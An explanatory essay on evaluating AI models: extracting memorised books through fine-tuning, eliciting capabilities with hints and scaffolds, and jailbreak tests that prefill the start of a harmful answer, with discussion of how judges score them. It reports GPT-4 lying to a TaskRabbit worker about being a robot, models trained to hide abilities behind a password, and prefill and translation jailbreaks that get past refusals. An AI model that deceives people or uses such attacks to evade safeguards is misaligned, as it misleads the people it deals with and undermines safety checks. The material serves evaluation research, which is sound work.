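Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, helps a model much more than a longer prompt does because it changes the model itself. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all since superseded, to produce book excerpts of 300 to 500 words from plot summaries written by GPT-4o. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books left out of this training and generated 100 outputs per excerpt.

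Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text by 32 other authors. The headline figure, up to 85–90% of a held-out book, relies on the five-word matches that Cooper disputes, so the breakdown by length is more informative. In the experiments with other authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but more than three-quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of a book. Long runs covered much more of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, which is too much to reasonably attribute to chance.

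Liu and colleagues offer three checks on the shorter matches:

- **Unrelated books.** They scored the outputs for one book against a different book and got an average of 11.1%. This allows for the large number of outputs, but not for clues in the summaries, because the summaries described the wrong book.
- **The original model.** GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 7.4% on average and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. This suggests that the summaries alone don't give much away. However, the original model's more ornate style would also have produced fewer of a novel's ordinary phrases.
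- **Overlap with the summary.** Summaries that shared more words with their excerpts did not lead to noticeably longer matches, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.09. This is good evidence that the summaries didn't supply the long passages, but it doesn't cover the short ones.

The models might have produced the long passages because fine-tuning taught them something new, or because it reactivated text they had already memorised. Fine-tuning can't have taught them the words of the held-out books, which were not in the fine-tuning data, but it could have taught them the skill of turning a summary into a novelist's prose.

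To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on other material and tried to extract *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which the models had almost certainly seen in pretraining, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised the coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages. If practice at expanding summaries were enough, these stories should have worked too. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reactivates memorised text rather than teaching new content.

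The control is good evidence that the task is not the explanation. It is weaker evidence that the fine-tuning text has to come from the pretraining data, because Woolf's prose also differs from machine-written stories in style and vocabulary. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after the training cutoff would separate these explanations. The researchers also ran this comparison on only one target book.

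The results for Llama 3.1 405B are more direct evidence of reactivation, because the developer released versions from before and after post-training. The pretrained version reached 92.0% coverage and reproduced up to 2,680 words. The chat version reached only 10.5–24.5%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to 49.7–80.3%. Post-training had therefore mostly suppressed the text of the books without erasing it, and fine-tuning made much of it accessible again.

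A result like this is evidence about what the original model had memorised, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user of that model would see. The procedure is also laborious. Cooper criticises the paper for not reporting what the experiments cost, which readers need to judge whether anyone would copy a book this way.

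## Capability tests with hints, scaffolds and expert help

In a test for memorised text, an evaluator can compare the prompt with the output to see who supplied which words. This is rarely possible in capability tests, because the target is a solved task and help can take many forms. A tester might give an agent a web browser, a supplier's address or a timely hint. Any of these can determine whether the agent completes the task, even though none of them appears in the finished work.

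### Removing an obstacle or doing part of the work

Some help removes an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's attempts at 165 tasks on copies of ordinary websites, such as a shop and a map service. One task asked for the driving time between two towns. The agent found it, about three hours and 24 minutes, but wrote its final action in an invalid format, so the software recorded an error. A tester who fixed the format would not be helping the agent find the route. Across four test settings, the review found 47 completed tasks that the automatic scorer had marked as failures.

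Other help supplies part of the behaviour being tested, such as the plan, the key idea or the choice of the next step. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 adventure games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only one milestone of a detective game in 1,000 turns. When the researchers gave it the subtasks, it reached every milestone in 758 turns. Those subtasks are the plan, so this is evidence that the model could follow a plan for the game but not that it could make one. In another game, which requires the player to recognise complex patterns, the agent failed to reach the first milestone even with hints, so it must have lacked something other than the plan.

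Whether help counts as part of the skill depends on the evaluator's claim. Gan and colleagues also tested a scaffold that checks each action's result and keeps notes on progress. It raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, from 23 to 31 of the 165 tasks. Keeping track of progress is part of doing a task on the web, so the score of 31 measures the model and the scaffold together. It is the right figure for a company that will deploy both, but not for a claim about the model alone.

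Retries supply part of the solution if a tester who knows the answer tells the agent to keep trying, but not if the agent decides for itself when it has finished.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included an excerpt in which the model lied to a human worker. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) told the story as a series of steps that GPT-4 took. In this account, GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

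The testers worked for ARC Evals, which later became METR. The group's write-up, *The TaskRabbit example*, reproduces most of the transcript and marks who wrote what.

| Part of the run | From the testers | From GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service | The job description and an offer of $20 |
| Resources | A TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 | |
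| Browsing | A researcher who carried out each command and described the resulting page in text | The commands |
| CAPTCHA at login | The idea of asking the worker again | The message to the worker and the screenshot |
| "Are you a robot?" | | The decision to hide the truth and the excuse |

The researcher who operated the browser removed an obstacle, because ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool. The help with the login changed the agent's reasoning. The agent had planned to delegate the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the image either, and a researcher replaced that reasoning with the observation that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. Deciding what to do when a plan fails is a large part of working autonomously, so the run is not evidence that GPT-4 could have got that far alone. The run also failed, because a second CAPTCHA timed out before the agent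 submitted the worker's answer.

ARC Evals intended such help to explore abilities slightly beyond the model's own. In its later tests, staff no longer helped agents that got stuck. They intervened only to get past refusals.

GPT-4 told the lie, and nobody had suggested the excuse to it. However, the testers had given it a false name and a task it might have failed by telling the truth, and a single run can't show how often GPT-4 would lie in that situation.

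### Paired runs with and without a hint

The most direct way to measure a hint's effect is to run the same task with and without it. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) did this in *Memphis*, using a task that involves managing people. In October 2026, they had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. Its goal was to build as many USB desk lamps as it could with 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and it built two. They then turned the first two shifts into a simulation in which another copy of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the city. The score is the number of acceptable lamps that reach the client on time.

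In half of the trials, the agent also received a one-page note from a fictional previous manager. The note named the district that sells electronics and said that shop staff usually know an electrician who can do the wiring. It listed earlier managers' mistakes, such as refusing ready-made stands because 150–220 pounds looked expensive. Each number in the table is an average over five versions of the simulated city.

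| Agent | Lamps without the note | Lamps with the note | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, round 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, round 2 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, round 3 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

Over its three rounds, Opus averaged 2.2 lamps without the note and 4.6 with it. Anyone who had stopped after the first round would have concluded that the note did not help Opus. Even with all three rounds, the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0.3 to 4.4 lamps.

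The trials with the note show that the simulated task is possible, which a score of 1.0 could not show. They don't show which part of the note mattered. Ahmed and Khalil think much of Sol's difficulty came from not knowing where to buy parts or how to organise the work. Any newcomer to Cairo would lack the addresses, so supplying them could count as removing an obstacle, unless finding suppliers is part of the skill being tested. But in two of the five cities, Sol turned down suitable stands as too expensive, and the note also explained how to judge their price. A third set of trials, with the addresses but without the list of mistakes, would help separate the effects of local knowledge and judgement.

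The gains are also a poor basis for comparing how well the two models use advice. Ahmed and Khalil revised the note twice while testing Sol, and the last revision added warnings about Sol's own mistakes. Opus had a different problem. It delivered fewer than nine lamps in 27 of its 30 trials, and in 22 of those it was limited by the number of stands it had bought. The note includes a warning that stands are scarce but doesn't list other places to look for them. The two models also ran in different scaffolds.

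An error in the simulation probably inflates the gains. The note's plan depends on the electricians who did the wiring, and in the simulation they always finished on time, although the real ones missed three of five promised times. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would reduce the number of lamps delivered in each trial with the note by between 0.04 and 2.3, depending on how long the delays lasted, and by somewhat more where an agent had delivered over nine. Most of Sol's gain would remain.

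An evaluator can also give hints in stages, much like lengthening a prefix. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o increasingly detailed human hints on hard office tasks, and its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. The hints were meant to simplify planning, so the higher score mostly reflects how well the model carries out a plan that someone else largely made.

### When guidance lowers a score

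A hint can mislead a model, so its score with a hint may not be the most it can do. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written guides to the websites used in 165 tasks. The guides described useful routes and required fields but not the answers. With up to 25 actions per task, the model completed 63 tasks with the guides and 57 without them. The net gain of six comes from 20 tasks it completed only with the guides and 14 it completed only without them.

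Some of the 14 failures seem to come from the guides. In one task, the agent needed a token for a news feed, but the guide sent it to a page for a different kind of token. In another, the agent needed a February sales report, and it entered the dates but never ran the report. Incomplete guides may be worse than none for an agent that follows them closely.

Chance probably explains many of the other changes, because each task had only one run in each condition. In a smaller comparison, with up to 15 actions, the outcome changed in 11 of the 143 tasks that had a guide (8%) and in 2 of the 22 that had none (9%). Two tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that outcomes can also change without a guide. To find out whether a guide helps or hurts on a particular task, an evaluator has to run that task several times in both conditions.

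Fu and colleagues found that an agent's own notes can mislead it too. After one day of simulated office work, their agent received feedback on the steps it had missed and wrote down lessons for a second day of similar tasks. With GPT-4o, its score on hard tasks rose from 0.20 to 0.24, but its score on easy tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.50. The notes often didn't cover the difficulties that came up on the second day. Evaluators measuring the most a model can do should therefore also test it without help.

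### Starting from a solved earlier stage

Evaluators learn little from paired runs when the agent almost never succeeds alone. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent completes each 5% of the time, so it completes both in 0.25% of runs. In 100 full runs, an evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. The evaluator runs each stage separately, with the earlier stages already complete, then multiplies the success rates. In the two-stage example, this gives an estimate with about a tenth of the variance for roughly the same computation. The evaluator supplies the first stage's solution when testing the second, but the calculation accounts for this help by including the agent's own 5% success rate on the first stage.

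The multiplication is valid only if every successful run passes through the same milestones in the same order. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this in 2024 on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent had submitted every intermediate result in order, the milestone estimates were generally close to the true rates. When they graded only the final answer, which is what usually matters in practice, the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval in seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimates significantly underestimated success overall. In a puzzle hunt through folders of files, for instance, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent got the right final answer in 79% of runs. The agent had found routes that skipped some of the milestones.

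The quality of the supplied solution matters too, because a neat solution can help an agent beyond completing the stage for it. In one task, the agent succeeded in 1% of full runs. The estimated success rate was 0.1% when the researchers started the second stage from the agent's own poor solutions to the first, and 4.3% when they started it from a solution written by a person.

### Counting an expert's choices in bits

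For stages that an agent never completes, the Google DeepMind researchers proposed having an expert choose its steps:

1. The model writes several possible next steps.
2. The software removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least probable.
3. The expert picks the first one that makes progress.
4. The choice costs one bit if it was at the top of the list, and more if it was further down.
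5. At the end of the run, the method adds up the bits and estimates the chance that the agent would have succeeded alone as

   2^(−total bits)

If the expert's choices add up to six bits, the estimate is 1/64. The idea is reasonable, because an agent that needs a lot of steering should be less likely to succeed without it. But the MATS researchers found that the estimates did not track the success rates of full runs. The table shows five of their ten tasks, and its last column gives the results of an alternative method they devised.

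| Task | Success in full runs | Estimate from bits | Estimate from share of useful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a simple program twice | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Calculating a volume of freon | 58% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Generating a number sequence | 72% | 14% | 65% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% | 98% |

The last task shows that the estimate can be far too low. The agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and repeats this through eight milestones. The task is very easy, but eight choices at one bit each give an estimated chance of success of 1/256, or 0.4%. Ten trivial steps would give 1/1,024, but if the agent took each step correctly 99% of the time, its actual chance of success would be about 90%.

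The method counts bits for every choice, including those the agent would have made anyway. Adding enough trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, can raise its bit count to that of a hard task. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, so no formula that converts total bits to a probability can be right for both.

In the MATS researchers' alternative, the expert counts how many of the proposed steps would make progress, including duplicates, then continues from the best one. The estimate is the product of the fractions of useful proposals at each step, so trivial steps now barely lower it. If nine of ten proposals are useful at one step, all ten at the next and five of ten at the last, the estimate is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 45%.

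These estimates were much closer, but the one for the freon task was less than half the true rate. The calculation counts every useless step as a failure of the whole task, but an agent can often recover from one. It can also overestimate the rate, because the expert always continues from the best proposal and so gives the agent a better position than it would usually reach. The researchers had the resources to check the method only on tasks where success was fairly common, although it would be most useful for tasks where success is rare. They advised against using any of these methods, including their own, for critical decisions, and trusted only the results of repeating the whole task.

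### Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches one

Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to bring out a skill that prompts don't. ARC Evals (2024) gives several reasons for measuring models with such enhancements. For example, people who steal or download a model can train it further, and outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted a model specifically to fail their tests.

If a model passes a test after fine-tuning, either it already had the skill or the training taught it. In *ARC Evals new report*, the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tests of autonomous action than an early version did. Between the two versions, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to be more helpful and less harmful. That training was not aimed at the tests, which suggests it made existing abilities easier to use, but comparing scores can't rule out that the model learned something new.

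*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this uncertainty by deliberately hiding abilities, training models to show them only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, even when they came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, also often worked but was less reliable.

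These locked models show how often a method misses a skill that the model has, whereas the unseen books in memorisation tests reveal false alarms. Locked models can't show how often fine-tuning would teach a skill that was absent. To measure that, an evaluator has to take a model that never had the skill and train it on the same demonstrations. Locked skills may also be easier or harder to recover than skills that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons.

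Final accuracy can't separate revealing from teaching, because a model can score 95% either way. The number of training examples isn't a clean test either, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). The paper instead measures how much information the model absorbed from the training data:

excess description length = bits needed to encode the answers during training − bits the final model needs for the same answers

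An answer with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. The first term counts the bits for each answer using the model as it was just before training on that answer, so the total includes every early mistake.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples and end up needing 0.1 bits per answer, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 93%. The first model needs 3 bits for each of the first ten answers and 0.1 for each of the rest, for a total of 129 bits. The final model would need 100 bits for the same answers, so the first model absorbed 29 bits. The second model improves slowly and averages 1.5 bits per answer, so it absorbed 1,500 − 100 = 1,400 bits. The first model seems to have already had the skill and needed only a little training to show it, whereas the second seems to have learned the skill during training.

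However, a low figure doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, because a simple new rule, such as always answering with the second option, also takes few bits to teach. The measure is most informative for skills too complicated to fit in 29 bits. A clear example is fine-tuning that brings back long passages of memorised books, since the missing text is far too long to specify in a few bits.

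### The attack on HAWK

The same questions arise when a model contributes to a real discovery. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) dates HAWK's withdrawal from the competition to 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

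HAWK's security relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a lattice in a way that hides its simple structure, and the secret key reveals that structure. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, break the attack into three steps:

1. Use a symmetry of HAWK's number system to build a second lattice from the public key. It has half as many dimensions as the original, and some of its shortest vectors lead to the secret key.
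2. Find those vectors with an algorithm that Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, published in 2023.
3. Turn the right vector into a working key with a method from 2025.

Ducas's algorithm was no faster than the best known attack when applied directly to the original lattice. The last step comes from *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025), which showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's security in bits. Van Gent and Pulles had not found a way to get that symmetry from the public key, but the new first step provides one.

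Straznickas and Weis estimate that the attack reduces the number of operations needed to break the middle-sized version of HAWK from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still impractical, but HAWK would need keys about twice as large to restore its security, and its main attraction was efficiency. The attack also recovers real keys for the smallest version in a few hours on one server, so anyone can check that it works.

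Anthropic describes in some detail who contributed what. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Human advice covered only project management, such as how to track ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results. The company also supplied mathematical software, access to published papers and a scaffold in which several copies of the model worked together. The model reviewed the literature, ran experiments and found the key idea. One copy rejected that idea as infeasible, but another saw how to make it work. By the distinction used above, the human help mostly removed obstacles, and the published papers supplied a large part of the solution.

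HAWK's designers and earlier attackers put more weight on the papers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Ducas's view that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. Van Gent thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. He may be right, but steps look smaller in hindsight. Straznickas and Weis quote a report from the US standards institute, written before the attack, according to which earlier techniques of this kind appeared not to apply to HAWK's number system. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer takes a position between these, describing the attack as a thorough application of known tools with no fundamentally new mathematics, but is impressed that the model needed so little detailed guidance.

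According to Leiden University, a person reached similar results later the same week. If that person worked independently, their work is a backup cause, like the second rock thrown at the bottle, and does not reduce the model's contribution. It is still useful evidence of how difficult the missing step was.

Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, needed a different kind of help. The model at first responded that no improvement was possible. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, refused to let it switch to another cipher and later reminded it that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Over three days it received only three substantive messages, none containing any cryptography, and it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. This help was almost purely elicitation, since the technical ideas came from the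 model. But the researcher decided to persist, and judging which problems are worth persisting with is part of research skill.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the model and chose to present its strongest results. They show what the model can do with this kind of support, but not how often similar projects fail. For AES, Anthropic published the model's reasoning from the session in which it found the main idea, so outsiders can check part of the account.

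A paired run could test how much the HAWK attack depended on earlier work. An evaluator would repeat the project without van Gent and Pulles's paper in the library, at a cost of about $100,000 per attempt. The model's training data would also have to end before the paper appeared in 2025.

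## Jailbreak tests that begin the harmful answer for the model

Chatbots tend to refuse at the very start of a reply. A prefill in a jailbreak test supplies that start, so it replaces the words in which the model would have refused. Unlike a hint in a capability test, it may not help the model do the task. Such a test can show whether a model stops once a harmful answer is under way, but not whether the model would have begun one.

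### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then supplied the beginnings of harmful answers written by another model. As these got longer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. The paper calls this weakness shallow safety alignment. Longer beginnings also contained more of the answer, so getting past the refusal doesn't explain the whole rise.

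Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach models to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that gives harmful instructions and then refuses. When training rewards or penalises the model's own replies, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely has a harmful continuation to correct.

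The reverse test used the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training. The model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When evaluators supplied the first words of a refusal, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. That drop is poor evidence that the base model is safe, just as a harmful answer after a supplied agreement is poor evidence that a chatbot is willing to help.

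*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined the internal states of small models during such a test. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, but only three with one. A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of each request rated the requests the model now answered as no less harmful than those it had refused. The model therefore complied even though its internal state had marked the requests as harmful. In a base model without safety training, blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill cut the rate of harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. So the prefill seems to work mostly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which safety training had not overcome.

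*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes shallow refusals to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what is already written. Other work suggests that developers can reduce the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, so the model can act on them if it is trained or prompted to stop. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged training order that nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the resulting models resisted prefills better. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method makes a model assess the request before committing to an answer, although overwriting that decision still changes how safe the reply is.

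### What the judge counts as harmful

A jailbreak test's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer counted as harmful. A program or another language model, called the judge, usually decides which answers count, and its rules can affect the rate more than the attack does.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models and scored the answers in three ways. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a judge model also had to rate the answer as specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna 7B and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

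Prefill tests have the same problem. Kwon's model failed to refuse 97 of 100 requests, but only about half of its replies contained harmful instructions.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, give the judge a reference to compare each answer with. It lists keywords for the request and the main points that a complete answer would cover. The judge then sorts each answer into one of five categories:

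- **Rejective:** the model refuses.
- **Irrelevant:** the answer is about something else.
- **Unhelpful:** the answer is on the topic but too vague to use.
- **Incorrect:** the answer is detailed but wrong or unworkable.
- **Successful:** none of the above applies.

The test used 200 harmful requests, five jailbreaks that disguise the request, and four models that are now old. Five graduate students also graded the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. The table gives the average success rate over the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak.

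| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Search for stock refusals | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 39% |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 36% |
| StrongREJECT, a scoring guide for a judge model | 21% |
| Liu and colleagues' judge without the reference | 18.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' judge with the reference | 10% |
| Human graders | 11% |

Well over two-thirds of the answers that GPT-4 counted as successes failed by the human standard. Most failed answers were vague or off topic, and few were detailed but wrong. Using a reference removed nearly half the successes that the new judge would otherwise have counted. However, two judges can report the same average and still disagree about individual answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the references, which may be wrong, so an answer that matches one may be wrong too.

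Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, check correctness more directly. Their program splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence for each step, checks that the steps are in a workable order and scores the whole answer. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled answers that had previously counted as successes.

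They also collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to seem helpful while giving false information. Five existing judging methods passed 57–96% of these, and the new program still passed 42%. Nobody checked each answer independently, so some may have been partly correct. Even so, the result is a problem for prefill studies that assume detailed answers are true.

A strict judge can also miss harmful answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) compared two judges, Granite and HarmBench, with human labels on about four million replies from one small model, with ten thousand attempts per request. Of the replies Granite flagged, 14% were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench and 88% for replies that both flagged. But among harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%.

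People labelled 96 of the replies that both judges passed and found three harmful. If that share held across all of the roughly 3.8 million replies the judges passed, they missed about 119,000 harmful ones, about four times as many as they caught. The estimate is rough because it rests on three cases, and the labels also counted partial and degraded answers as harmful. Evaluators should still have people read a sample of the passed replies as well as the successful jailbreaks.

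### Whether the judge sees the supplied words

If a judge reads the prefill as part of the answer, it may attribute the tester's words to the model. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) avoided this by showing their judges only the original request and the text the model generated.

A judge that can't see the prefill may misread a continuation that starts mid-sentence or refers back to the prefill. Evaluators can instead show the prefill, label it as the tester's and tell the judge to score only what follows. Judges may not follow that instruction reliably, so a sample is worth scoring both ways. Neither method removes content that the model repeats from the prefill. Removing it requires comparing the two texts, as with the overlap measures described earlier.

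In tests by Struppek and colleagues, several models that write out their reasoning before answering produced detailed harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful jailbreaks. That is right for a downloaded model, since its user can read the reasoning. For a service that hides the reasoning, an evaluator should score the final answer separately.

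### Subtracting what the model does without the prefill

A success rate with a prefill includes requests that the model would have answered anyway. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, therefore use a difference, which they call the prefill attack rate:

prefill attack rate = compliance with the prefill − compliance without it

The table shows this calculation for two invented models. The last column divides the difference by the share of requests that the model refused without the prefill, assuming that the prefill never turns an answer into a refusal.

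| | With prefill | Without prefill | Difference | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 5% | 65 points | 68% |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 14% |

Reporting only the 70% makes the models look equally unsafe, while reporting only the difference makes B look much safer, even though B answers 65% of harmful requests when simply asked. A small difference can mean either that a model's refusals are robust or that it rarely refuses, so a report should include both compliance rates.

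Gautam and colleagues measured differences of 52 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. After they trained each model to make the same predictions with a prefill as without one, the difference fell to zero for both. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's original figure as 52 points, possibly because of a different set of requests.) The results table gives only the differences, so readers can't tell whether the trained models refused everything or complied equally often in both conditions. The test also had only 50 pairs of requests and prefills, so even a model that complied with none of them could plausibly have a true compliance rate as high as 6%.

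Subtracting the rate of harmful answers to plain requests can reverse a conclusion about an attack. Keyword matching scored Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack on Vicuna at 100%. By the stricter judge, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 6% of the translated requests and 24% of the same requests in plain English, so the attack made harmful answers less common.

The baseline also needs as many attempts as the prefill test. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each and counted a request as answered if any of the 115 attempts worked. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these plain requests, so the prefills could add at most 17 points. When they reported the best single kind of prefill, they divided the plain attempts into 23 groups of five and reported the best group, which gives the baseline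 the same benefit from selection.

Trying each plain request only once can miss most of the harmful answers a model would give without a prefill. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests once. When they sent each request 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer to half of them. Comparing many prefilled attempts with one plain attempt would have wrongly attributed that increase to the prefill.

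More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each harmless reply for a harmful one, it has a 69% chance of reporting at least one success over 115 harmless replies. Giving both conditions the same number of attempts exposes both to this error but doesn't remove it, and if both success rates are near 100%, there may be no difference left to measure. Struppek and colleagues reduced the risk by requiring two judges to agree.

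### Harm added beyond the alternatives

A model can produce a correct, harmful answer that makes little difference to what the requester can do. Added harm is the difference it makes, and its size depends on which alternative the answer is compared with.

Suppose a correct answer has ten essential steps. The requester's prefill contains two and the model supplies the other eight. If the requester could have found six of those eight in an hour of searching the web, the model has added only two steps to what they could have found that way. If a free model without safeguards would have supplied all eight, the answer adds nothing to what the requester could have got from that model.

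Comparing the answer with the prompt shows what the model contributed. Comparing it with a web search better shows how much it helps someone who has no other model. To test this, the evaluator would give similar people the same task and the same time, with and without the model. Time matters because, as Struppek and colleagues point out, a search engine sends people to websites while a model gives them a concise answer. Wu and colleagues' method overlaps with this comparison, because a step that a web search can confirm is probably on the web already, though finding it may require knowing what to look for. The steps easiest to verify may therefore add the least harm.

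An unrestricted model is the right comparison for estimating what one developer's safeguards achieve. Struppek and colleagues compared three models with versions whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. The unrestricted versions answered 78–98% of the harmful requests, about as many as the originals did when a tester could try every prefill. The quality of the answers differed more. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth, but not correctness. It rated the prefilled answer better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS 120B, and the unrestricted version's answer better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models.

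A prefill can also make a model less capable. GPT-OSS 120B normally solves 96.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but most of the general-purpose prefills made it skip its usual reasoning, and its score fell by 10 to 54 points. The Qwen3-Next models lost little with most prefills. So a prefilled answer may not be the best a model could give, and evaluators can measure how much capability is lost to prefilling by using a harmless task with known answers.

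Both prefill studies, by Struppek and colleagues and by Gautam and colleagues, used an unrestricted Gemma model to write most of their openings. Someone who followed the same procedure would already have a model that answers harmful requests, so the relevant question for that person is how much better the target model's answer is than Gemma's.

Comparisons with other models can also understate the harm. If two developers release equally capable models without effective safeguards, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing because the other exists, even though withdrawing both would make a difference. This is the overdetermination problem described earlier. An evaluator can address it by also reporting a comparison with no model.

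### Information gained when a request is split up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what a requester learns instead of whether an answer looks harmful. They compare the requester's belief in the correct answer before and after the exchange:

information gain = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the requester still doesn't believe the correct answer. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.05, because the requester nearly knew the answer already. Convincing but false information makes the result negative, whereas a loose judge might count it as a success.

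The measure also covers requests split into harmless-looking parts. Suppose three replies raise the requester's belief from 0.25 to 0.40, then to 0.55 and finally to 0.90. Each reply might be harmless alone, so scoring them separately could give an attack success rate of zero. The measure scores the whole exchange at 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.25), or 1.15. The logarithms for the separate replies (0.47, 0.32 and 0.49) add up to the logarithm for the whole exchange, so an evaluator can see how much each reply contributed, although those contributions could change if the replies came in another order.

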